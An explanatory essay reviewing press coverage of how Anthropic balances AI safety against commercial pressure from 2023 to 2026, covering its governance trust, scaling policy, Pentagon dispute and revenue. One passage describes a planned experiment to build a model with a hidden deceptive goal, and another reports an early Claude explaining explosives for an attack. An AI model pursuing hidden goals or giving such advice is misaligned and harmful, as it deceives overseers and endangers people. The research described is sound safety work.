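# How journalists have portrayed the tension between safety and commerce at Anthropic

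## The first profiles: The New York Times and Vox in 2023

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei became president. In May 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that the split followed differences over OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. The researcher Andy Matuschak quotes the passage in his public note *Anthropic AI*. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose board must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Since 2023 journalists have asked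 whether such a company can warn about a technology while racing to build it and still stay true to that purpose.

Anthropic explained why it builds the technology it fears in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published that March. It argued that safety research needs frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models available at a given time, because the worst problems might arise only in systems near human ability and some techniques for making models safer do not work on small ones. Also, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone would need one to demonstrate it. Anthropic conceded that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Co-founder Jared Kaplan made the same case to US senators that December, in nearly the same words, in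 his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023).

Frontier models also need a lot of money. In 2023, Anthropic announced a $450 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital, with Google and the venture arms of Salesforce and Zoom among the other investors. In *Anthropic*, a separate note on the March essay, Matuschak found the company's reasoning unpersuasive partly because it left out incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees all stood to gain from going faster, and that a claim that they would hold back needed justification.

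### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave part of its answer on incentives on 19 September 2023, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's five members hold no Anthropic shares, but the trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value and lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or fundraising reached set milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years, and it still has that power, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the company's stock market listing.

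The company's board picked the first trustees: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and the heads of three charities, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Morley and colleagues add that the trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

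These powers concern who sits on the board, so the trust cannot itself halt a model or refuse an investor. Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. The company held that safety and sales usually support each other, because revenue pays for frontier research and because only a viable competitor can start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its safety practices to compete. The trust was meant for extreme events, such as pressure to be first to market with a model that might be catastrophic. Even then, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would rise over time. Anthropic called the structure an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it up as an example.

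### Roose and the sincerity of the staff

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, published *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* on 11 July 2023, the day that Anthropic released Claude 2. Anthropic, then a firm of 160 people, had agreed to interviews and let Roose spend weeks inside the company as it prepared the launch. He found that "dread was a dominant theme". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable new restaurant where the kitchen staff will talk only about food poisoning.

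For years, Roose wrote, nobody had questioned whether Anthropic's concern was genuine, partly because its leaders had been sounding the alarm for so long. By the summer of 2023 some sceptics did. They suggested that AI companies were stoking fear out of self-interest, or that talk of a model's destructive power was a backdoor way of marketing it. (Who, Roose asked, would not be tempted to try a chatbot that might wipe out humanity?)

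Earlier that year, the news site TechCrunch had obtained a leaked fundraising document in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion to train its next model, which it expected to be ten times as capable as the strongest systems then available. Anthropic also predicted that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". The leak gave doubters firmer grounds, and to some observers Anthropic looked like a company that wanted to win the race it was warning about. Roose asked whether it was hypocritical to sound the alarm about a race while helping to fuel it, and why a company so worried about powerful models did not simply stop building them.

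Dario Amodei had three replies. The practical one was that researchers need cutting-edge models to study their safety problems, and that the company also needs to release them because otherwise people will use less safe models built by others. The technical one was that discoveries that make a model more dangerous often help to make it safer, so that "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled with each other". His example was Constitutional AI, a training method in which Anthropic gives a model a written list of principles and a second model judges how well the first one follows them. Only a model with a good command of language can tell that it is breaking its own rules, or refuse a harmful request that a weaker model might let through. The moral one was that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, the field would be left to people who ignore such scruples.

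The technical reply can also be used against Anthropic. If the same discoveries advance both safety and capability, then safety research also speeds up the development of stronger models, which Anthropic had promised in March to make every effort to avoid. Roose found the moral reply the least convincing. It reminded him of the slogan that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, an argument he had rejected in other contexts. It also assumed that Anthropic's motives would stay pure as the race intensified, even if its safety work began to hurt its competitive position.

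The people he interviewed knew about that risk. The co-founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought it had drifted from its mission. They were confident in their precautions, and one of them, Ben Mann, hoped for a "safety race" in which each company would insist that its own model was the safest.

Roose was still reassured. He wondered how much election interference and online extremism the world might have avoided if the previous generation of start-up founders had worried this much about their products, and concluded that the technology industry could use more of Anthropic's anxiety.

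Roose's evidence gives some reason to doubt that the warnings were marketing. Employees kept steering conversations back to catastrophe, which is hard to explain as a sales technique, and their leaders had begun warning well before they had Claude to sell. But Roose gathered this evidence as the company's guest in the weeks before a product launch, and not everyone was equally worried. Mann told him that he was "actually not too concerned". The evidence also does not answer Roose's question of why the company did not simply stop, since people who sincerely believe in the danger have more reason to stop than cynics do.

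### Matthews and the choice of a private company

Dylan Matthews's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* followed in Vox on 17 July 2023 and drew on a visit he had made in early May. Roose had mainly examined whether the staff meant what they said. Matthews was more willing to assume that they did, and focused on whether a private company is the right institution for the work.

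Matthews was also closer to his subject. He wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox, and recognised several employees from effective altruism conferences. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and it was an early source of concern about AI risk. The article disclosed that the foundation of James McClave, a hedge fund manager who had invested in Anthropic, paid for part of Future Perfect's work. Future Perfect had also received a grant for a reporting project from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, another Anthropic investor and the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The section paused the project after the allegations against him came out in November 2022.

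The Vox article now contains figures from two dates. The July version used a valuation (the price investors put on the whole company) of $4.1 billion, from a funding round that March. On 25 September Vox added that Amazon had invested $1.25 billion and might go up to $4 billion. This brought Anthropic's total funding to at least $2.7 billion and possibly $5.45 billion, including about $1.45 billion from other investors. The leaked target of $5 billion, which had looked large in the spring, was perhaps already within reach.

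Matthews opened with a meeting at which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, described a plan to make a version of Claude that lies. The team would give the model a public goal, such as answering users helpfully, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They would then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, the standard method of correcting a model's behaviour, and see whether the deception survived. Kaplan, who led the meeting, warned Hubinger against assuming the result. He said ordinary training might remove simple deception just because deceiving is inefficient, and that would be worth knowing too. Hubinger agreed but said that if the deception vanished, the team could not be sure they had tried hard enough to produce it.

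Matthews called this "the paradox at the heart of Anthropic". To learn whether a model can deceive people, the company has to build one that tries its best to deceive them. Anthropic had described such experiments in its March essay and said it would not run them on models capable of serious harm. That limits the danger of any one experiment, but it leaves the wider paradox that the company builds ever stronger models to learn whether stronger models are safe.

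David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who had organised an open letter on the risk of human extinction from AI, doubted that this kind of learning works. He told Matthews that a system might be deceptive, or might have failures that hardly any test would reveal. Hubinger's difficulty therefore applies to real products too, since a clean test result can mean either that the model is safe or that the testers missed something. Krueger concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the others should all agree to stop. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a former Future Perfect reporting fellow who had interviewed Anthropic staff for a private assessment of the company, had a more mundane worry. She wrote that a firm could study the most advanced models without publishing anything, but has an incentive to release them if it wants a reputation as a top laboratory.

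Anthropic's leaders answered the charge that they were speeding up the race by saying they were behind. They had held back an early Claude in 2022, and OpenAI had released its models sooner and more often. Matthews replied that a company can push the market leader without overtaking it. Coca-Cola comfortably leads Pepsi, but without that competition it would probably charge more and bring out fewer new drinks. He granted that Anthropic was not trying to overtake OpenAI, which might leave OpenAI room to slow down. He presented the comparison as reasoning about markets and offered no direct evidence of what was driving OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI declined to comment for the article.

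Amodei's account of the race to the top makes the comparison harder to dismiss. He told Matthews that no company wants to look like the unsafe one, so a visibly careful competitor pushes the others to invest more in safety. He pointed to the growing effort at OpenAI and Google DeepMind on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. OpenAI published an interpretability paper the week Matthews visited, and its researchers had shown Anthropic a draft some weeks earlier. This is weak evidence that Anthropic caused the change. But if rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety research, they are presumably watching its products too.

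Matthews paid more attention than Roose to Anthropic's investors and trustees. Roose had noted personal ties such as Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in the effective altruist movement. One of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Matthews, whom Anthropic had given an early look at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, observed that the people chosen to restrain the company seemed to come disproportionately from that movement. He wrote that the hope was for the trust to act as a kind of "kill switch". Daniela Amodei told him that the company warned investors during fundraising that it might not suit anyone who cared only about returns.

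While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei had championed a clause in its charter that committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI. Anthropic had made no equivalent promise. When Matthews raised this with Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of policy, Clark said he was sceptical of corporate governance in general because "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours". He said Anthropic might do something similar if human-level AI seemed near, but that the commitments that mattered had to come from governments.

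Clark thought that frontier models could help bring about those commitments, because policymakers respond to a danger they can see in an existing system. For example, an earlier version of Claude had told a user which explosives would suit a particular terrorist attack and how to make them, and the company then corrected the fault. Matthews suggested that this amounted to building a super bomb so that people would regulate it. Clark answered that he wanted to show people where the technology led so that they could regulate it before anyone had the bomb.

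Matthews found Clark "palpably afraid" of what AI could do. Similar fear had reassured Roose, but Matthews also reported Clark's warning that the company's incentives are bad, and sincere fear does not protect against bad incentives. After the visit, Anthropic announced a partnership with Zoom, one of its investors. Matthews reasoned that a company that needs another such deal to stay in business may release a model before it is sure the model is safe. He wrote that government agencies have perverse incentives too, but not that one.

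Matthews acknowledged that the public alternative was not ready. Anthropic was advertising for a software engineer with a bachelor's degree and two to three years' experience at $300,000 to $450,000 a year, plus stock. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US government funds, offered $120,000 to $144,000 for a machine learning scientist with a doctorate and at least two years' experience. Matthews admitted that he would have gone private too. But Clark had told him it was "a real weird thing that this is not a government project", and Matthews ended by asking policymakers whether the public or private interests should fund frontier safety research if it costs this much.

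## TIME's reporting on Anthropic's safety promises, 2024 to 2026

In September 2023, two months after Roose and Matthews published their articles, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to safety measures. Journalists could now check the company's conduct against a written promise. Billy Perrigo of TIME wrote about the policy in 2024, when Anthropic was offering it as an example to the industry, and again in 2026, when the company gave up the policy's central pledge.

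For *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024), Perrigo spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters and interviewed Dario Amodei and nine senior employees. The company had grown to about 500 people and had raised more than $7 billion. Its latest model, Claude 3, was by some measures the most capable publicly available, so the AI company with the most cautious reputation was also selling one of the most advanced models. The people Perrigo met saw no contradiction in that. Amodei repeated the company's case for building the systems it studies and called the dangers of AI "an empirical question".

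The policy was meant to keep that work safe. Perrigo wrote that Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped the pledge would start the race to the top and eventually lead governments to write binding rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since published similar policies, which was better evidence for his theory than Matthews had been able to report a year earlier.

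Jack Clark went further, telling Perrigo that Anthropic's "essential bet" was that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, the company rarely has to choose between its purpose and its sales. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2025 profile of Amodei partly supports Clark's claim. In it, Peter Zaffino, chief executive of the insurer AIG, said he had picked Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing data sources accurately. But an insurer that pays for accurate citations may not pay for protection against bioweapons, which mostly benefits people who are not Anthropic's customers.

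Perrigo was less sure that the bet would hold. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million and expected frontier models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion. On that trend the next generation would need about $10 billion. Perrigo listed where the money might come from, and several of the options threatened the company's independence. Big technology firms might want changes to its public benefit structure, harder selling would expose it further to the market's incentives, and a larger competitor might try to buy it. (Amodei was also open to government funding.)

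Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies AI, told Perrigo that Anthropic and its imitators had set up "a process that could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Strait objected to companies setting their own thresholds, not to the policies themselves, and wanted governments to set the thresholds instead.

Perrigo disclosed that TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, is chief executive of Salesforce, which had invested in Anthropic. TIME repeated the disclosure in 2026. Its coverage had become more critical by then, so there is little sign that the investment protected Anthropic from criticism.

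### The models Anthropic held back

Perrigo's profile opens in the summer of 2022, with Amodei deciding whether to release the first Claude. Earlier accounts of that decision differed in their details. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research first. Roose wrote in *The New York Times* that the company had built it months before ChatGPT and held it back because employees feared misuse. In Vox, Matthews quoted Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer, as saying that Anthropic had something as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022 and did not feel it could release it safely. Other employees told Matthews that they had feared adding to an arms race.

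In Perrigo's version, Anthropic had only just finished training Claude that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Amodei himself decided to hold it back, because he worried about the consequences and wanted to avoid triggering a race. Only Perrigo estimated the cost, writing that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars". He gave no source for the figure, which presumably assumes that Claude would have had success similar to ChatGPT's.

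Anthropic's reason for holding back matters more than the month. A few more months of testing might have been enough if the company feared misuse, but if it feared a race, holding back could work only as long as everyone else did too, and OpenAI did not. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He compared the position to the prisoner's dilemma, the game theory puzzle in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither does. He said he wanted to change the industry so that companies no longer faced that choice.

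In October 2023, researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown, judged the episode favourably in a study of "costly signals", actions that reveal a company's intentions because they are expensive to fake. They argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to spur by waiting until another company had released a similar product. One of the researchers, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

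But a sacrifice meant to prove commitment persuades only people who can verify it. Anthropic published its account after ChatGPT had succeeded, and every later version relies on the word of its staff. The company left a better record in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that Anthropic gave the model to selected partners and published a 244-page system card. The card describes the model's abilities and risks, so outsiders could at least read the reasons for the decision.

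Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a shorter delay that occurred in February 2025. Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff warned Amodei on Slack that the model might help someone create a bioweapon. At the time, Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels. At AI Safety Level 2, a model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be no more useful than what a search engine would find. At Level 3, it could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make or use one. A Level 3 model required stronger safeguards, and until they were ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or withhold it.

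Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, when the warning about the model came. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that they offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, and that Amodei, speaking by video, told them they would do a bad job that way. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful".

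TIME (2026) retold the episode in *The Most Disruptive Company in the World*, a cover story by Harry Booth and Perrigo that appeared online on 11 March. In this version, the conference is in Santa Clara, five testers turn a hotel bed on its side to use as a desk, and the delay lasts 10 days. Logan Graham, who leads the team, recalled it as "a fun and interesting day", and Amodei does not appear in the scene. A week of tests fits within a 10-day delay, so the accounts conflict on little except the town, though each reflects well on the person who told the story.

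The delay suggests that a safety concern could interrupt a launch at an awkward moment. But the model passed the tests, so Anthropic never had to decide what to do with a finished product that failed them. Amodei admitted to Bloomberg Businessweek that "you can't really fight the market head-on". In the same article, Matthew Yglesias, a writer on economics and policy whom Amodei has consulted about his essays, credited the company with good faith but doubted that this was enough, because "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe".

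### The 2026 revision of the policy

On 24 February 2026, Perrigo reported in a TIME exclusive that Anthropic had dropped the policy's central pledge, which he described as a promise never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, told him that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", but denied that the change was a U-turn. In the March cover story, Kaplan added that it had been "naive" to think Anthropic could find bright lines between danger and safety.

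Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Perrigo that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without the old rules' thresholds, which would have set off an alarm when a model crossed one, the danger could rise a little with each model, and there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding measures are in the industry list, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It aims to have independent experts review these reports. According to TIME, the company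 would still delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the argument the company used to justify building frontier models in 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top. In 2024 Amodei had expected the policy to lead competitors to raise their standards, but two years later Anthropic loosened it because competitors might not follow. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had forced Anthropic to fall behind.

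In 2024, Perrigo presented the pledge as a limit on releasing models, and his June 2025 entry on Anthropic for TIME's list of influential companies did the same. In 2026, he presented it as a limit on training them. The original policy covered both, committing Anthropic to pause the scaling of its models or delay their deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic had announced the idea in March 2023 as a plan to "only develop" models beyond a certain threshold if it could meet safety standards. The 2026 description therefore included the limit on training that Perrigo had left out in 2024. That limit was the more commercially costly of the two, since a company that cannot train its next model soon has nothing new to sell.

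The word "guarantee" is harder to defend, because Anthropic describes the old promise as one to bring risks down to "acceptable levels", which is less than certainty. The cover story's phrase "binding commitment" also needs qualifying, because in June 2025 Perrigo had called the policy voluntary and non-binding. The pledge was binding only in the sense that it allowed few excuses. As Strait had pointed out, nobody outside the company could enforce it.

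Other outlets chose verbs of varying strength. Semafor used "eases" in its article's web address, but the text said that Anthropic "dropped its pledge". TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) and AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* also used mild verbs, while Futurism wrote that the new version "drops its core safety commitment". In TIME's cover story, the company "softened" its commitment on one page and was "dropping" it a few pages later. "Dropped" is accurate for the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, but the gentler verbs suit the policy as a whole because it gained new reporting requirements.

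Reporters also disagreed about the cause. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense* linked the change to a contract dispute that was reaching a crisis that week. According to TBPN Digest, a company spokeswoman denied any connection and blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The valuation has no bearing on whether Kaplan's argument about pausing alone is sound, but investors who had paid that price stood to lose from a pause, and Anthropic had removed the rule most likely to force one.

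Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the old policy had never deserved its reputation. She said Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the ordinary errors and harms of existing chatbots, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that had served as marketing.

### The Pentagon dispute

Booth and Perrigo's cover story was mainly about Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model cleared for classified work. That autumn officials asked to change the terms to permit "all lawful use". TIME reported that Anthropic agreed to loosen many of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

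These limits were narrower than they may sound. Anthropic argued only that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control autonomous weapons without a human, not that such weapons were wrong. It also did not object to lawful surveillance of foreigners by the same methods. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told TIME that he could not run a department of three million people on exceptions he could not imagine. He also feared the company might switch off its model during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit the military's use of its technology case by case.

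On 24 February, the day the revised safety policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the terms. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never publicly applied to an American company. An unnamed source told Semafor, in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that the label would keep Anthropic's products out of government even through third parties, which could cripple its business with other large customers. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five year existence* (2026) noted that the company's staff might care unusually strongly about principle, and that Anthropic had already turned down other income, such as from advertising in Claude and romantic chatbots.

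Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and that evening OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo Amodei blamed the rift partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or give him "dictator-style praise". Michael called this a "total fabrication".

TIME credited Anthropic for its refusal, writing that the company "did not buckle". But Booth and Perrigo immediately pointed out that it had softened its safety policy the same week, and asked what other compromises it would make. The refusal is stronger evidence of principle than the delays of 2022 and 2025, because outsiders could see the threat before Amodei answered it. Refusing hurt Anthropic less than had seemed likely, though Amodei could hardly have counted on that at the time. Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store, more than a million people a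 day were signing up, and Anthropic said that the final designation covered only military contracts.

The two sides were also closer to agreement than a stand on principle suggests. On the last day, Anthropic's executives believed they were near a compromise, though they still disagreed with the Pentagon about whether it could use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans bought from commercial sellers. Two weeks after the cover story, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a court filing that contained an email from Michael. He had written "we are very close here" on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter naming it a supply-chain risk. Some of Amodei's colleagues and advisers were urging him to revive the talks quietly.

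Booth and Perrigo also reported a harsher view, held by Anthropic's detractors, that the company had raced to give the government new powers of surveillance and war-fighting, and that its competitors had undercut it as soon as it tried to set limits. The reporters themselves called the episode the race to the bottom that Amodei had feared. They also found unease inside the company about the jobs that Claude might destroy. "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," said Deep Ganguli, who leads the team that studies Claude's effects on work.

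Much of this reporting depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, a post in his newsletter, Booth wrote that he spent three days at the company's headquarters in February to learn how it was using Claude to build Claude's successors faster. When the dispute became public, he and Perrigo called defence officials and people familiar with both sides of the talks. He ended the post by thanking Danielle Ghiglieri, an Anthropic press officer, for being willing to give "deep access" and for never avoiding hard questions.

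Such thanks are a common courtesy, and a story that includes Ganguli's remark is not uncritical. Still, the access affected what readers saw. The story shows Anthropic's employees in their offices and in a hotel room with an upturned bed, but presents the Pentagon's case mostly through quotations from Michael. TIME partly made up for this by publishing the full transcript of its interview with Michael the same day as the cover story.

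## Reporting on revenue and funding, 2025 to early 2026

Roose, Matthews and Perrigo reported from inside Anthropic's offices with the company's consent. Its sales figures, however, first became public through people who had seen them and talked to reporters, many of whom worked for The Information, a subscription news site for technology executives and investors. In 2023, Heeter and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Projects At Least $850 Million in Annualized Revenue Rate Next Year* cited two such people for the company's forecast for the end of 2024. Annualized revenue, also called run-rate revenue, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Three months earlier, Anthropic had told some investors that its annualized revenue was $100 million and would reach $500 million.

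In March 2025 The Information reported that the company had beaten even the higher forecast. More leaks followed that summer, and by September Anthropic was publishing its revenue figure itself when it announced new funding. Fortune reported two of these announcements, in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) and *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Between the two, Reuters reported an internal goal of $9 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, in *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025). Anthropic later said it had reached about $9 billion, in one of several company statements that Willison (2026) collected on his blog.

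| Date | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Who reported it and where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | – | The Information, from a person who had seen the numbers |
| March 2025 | $1.4 billion | $61.5 billion | Revenue: The Information, from the same person. Valuation: Reuters, from a funding round |
| Summer 2025 | Nearly $5 billion | $170 billion, under discussion | The Information, which credited the valuation to a person who had spoken to company executives |
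| September 2025 | Over $5 billion | $183 billion | Anthropic's announcement, reported by Goldman |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | – | Anthropic's statement of April 2026, quoted by Willison |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion | Anthropic's announcement, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez |

Annualized revenue is far higher than a year's sales for a company growing this quickly. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, about half the year-end figure in the table. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), published in The Next Web, attributes that number to a draft of the company's stock market prospectus that Reuters saw. The Information reported in July that annualized revenue had passed $4 billion, but the company had taken in only $1.2 billion in the first six months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

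The measure also assumes that customers will keep spending at the same pace. Willison quotes a more exact formula from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who got it from an unnamed source. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds 12 times one month's subscription revenue. The draft prospectus warned that many of the largest customers had no long-term contracts and could cut their spending or stop.

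Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's requires even more care. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) pointed out that the two companies account differently for some sales made through cloud partners, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Reporters sometimes blurred the distinction between annualized revenue and actual sales. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, wrote that the company could "bring in" as much as $26 billion in 2026. Reuters had given that number as the top of a target range for annualized revenue. Anthropic's forecast of actual sales for 2026 was then about $15 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, so Kahn seems to have mistaken the annualized target for a forecast of the year's sales.

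The leaks were accurate. In November 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic expected $4.7 billion in revenue that year, which was very close to the actual figure. There is no sign that the sources inflated the numbers, though some may have stood to gain from publicity. The summer report appeared while Anthropic was still raising money, and news of fast growth helps a company sell shares.

### The Information and the investors' view

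The Information wrote about Anthropic mainly as a business. On 13 February 2025 its AI newsletter ran an item headlined "Anthropic Strikes Back", which presented the company's new reasoning model as a late entry in a race that OpenAI had started. That month, safety staff delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet over concerns about bioweapons, but the delay became public only later. The March report on revenue opened by saying that "Anthropic's year is off to a good start", then compared sales with the company's projections and with OpenAI's past revenue.

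Later headlines followed the same pattern. The Information reported in November 2025 that Anthropic projected as much as $70 billion in revenue in 2028. Early in 2026 it reported that the company had raised its revenue forecasts again, to as much as $18 billion for 2026, but that costs were growing faster than revenue and Anthropic would not generate cash until 2028, a year later than planned. It warned in the opening paragraphs that this "could weigh on investors' minds" before a stock market listing. Its March article on "Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth" examined how the company counted its sales. In April, Muppidi's *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year* opened with the question "What could stop Anthropic now?" and compared the company's sales with its own targets.

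The Information's routine reports on Anthropic's finances mostly left out safety, and the risks they covered were costs, rivals and prices. This is normal for a publication whose readers invest in technology companies or compete with them. Other outlets, including Fortune, also relied on its figures. During the Pentagon dispute, The Information did write about principle, describing Anthropic's quarrels as a mix of "fierce battles over principles" and grudge matches.

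*How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026), a long profile published in the summer of 2026, covered safety and commerce together. It described a meeting with investors and advisers earlier that year. The public had a very low opinion of AI, and one director suggested trying to win people over by promoting its benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to a person who was there. During that summer's football World Cup, Anthropic ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

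Some investors were unhappy with this. A fund manager who had met the company wished that Amodei would "stop scaring everyone", and existing investors complained in private chats that his support for regulation was hurting Anthropic and the wider industry. Before investing, one Silicon Valley investor had noted the unusual risk that Amodei did not seem to care about making money. These people admitted they had little influence over him.

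Matthews and Perrigo had worried that commerce would weaken Anthropic's commitment to safety, while the investors in this profile worried that this commitment would damage the business. The investors' complaints are decent evidence that Amodei's warnings are not just marketing, because people who stood to profit from good marketing wanted him to stop. The complaints are weaker evidence about what the company does with its models, since a chief executive can keep warning of catastrophe while building as fast as his rivals.

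### Fortune and the case that safety sells

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, gave the most favourable reading of the growth in his cover story of 2 December 2025. He called Anthropic's commercial success "in some ways profoundly ironic", because its founders had left OpenAI partly over that company's emphasis on products. He argued that the success came about because safety had turned out to attract business customers. One section was titled "Safety leads to sales", which is close to the bet Jack Clark described to TIME in 2024.

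Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want. Companies want a model that follows instructions, does not invent facts and does not reveal secrets, and research on controlling models helps with all three. He also argued that selling to businesses gave Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers, because a consumer company tends to earn money from advertising, which rewards it for making its products addictive.

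Kahn's strongest evidence came from Nick Johnston of Salesforce, who said that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company closer to Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure than others. Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic, so Johnston was not neutral, but Kahn added that independent safety tests supported the customers' view.

The other customers in the article gave different reasons. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for one product because it wrote good code. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time needed to prepare clinical trial reports from 12 weeks or more to minutes, and Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations. Kahn wrote that Claude was winning customers "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about", above all coding. In a newsletter published the same day, *How Anthropic’s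 safety first approach won over big business* (2025), he called safety "part of the answer". That is a fairer summary of his evidence than the claim in the cover story's print headline that big business "loves" Anthropic's concern with safety.

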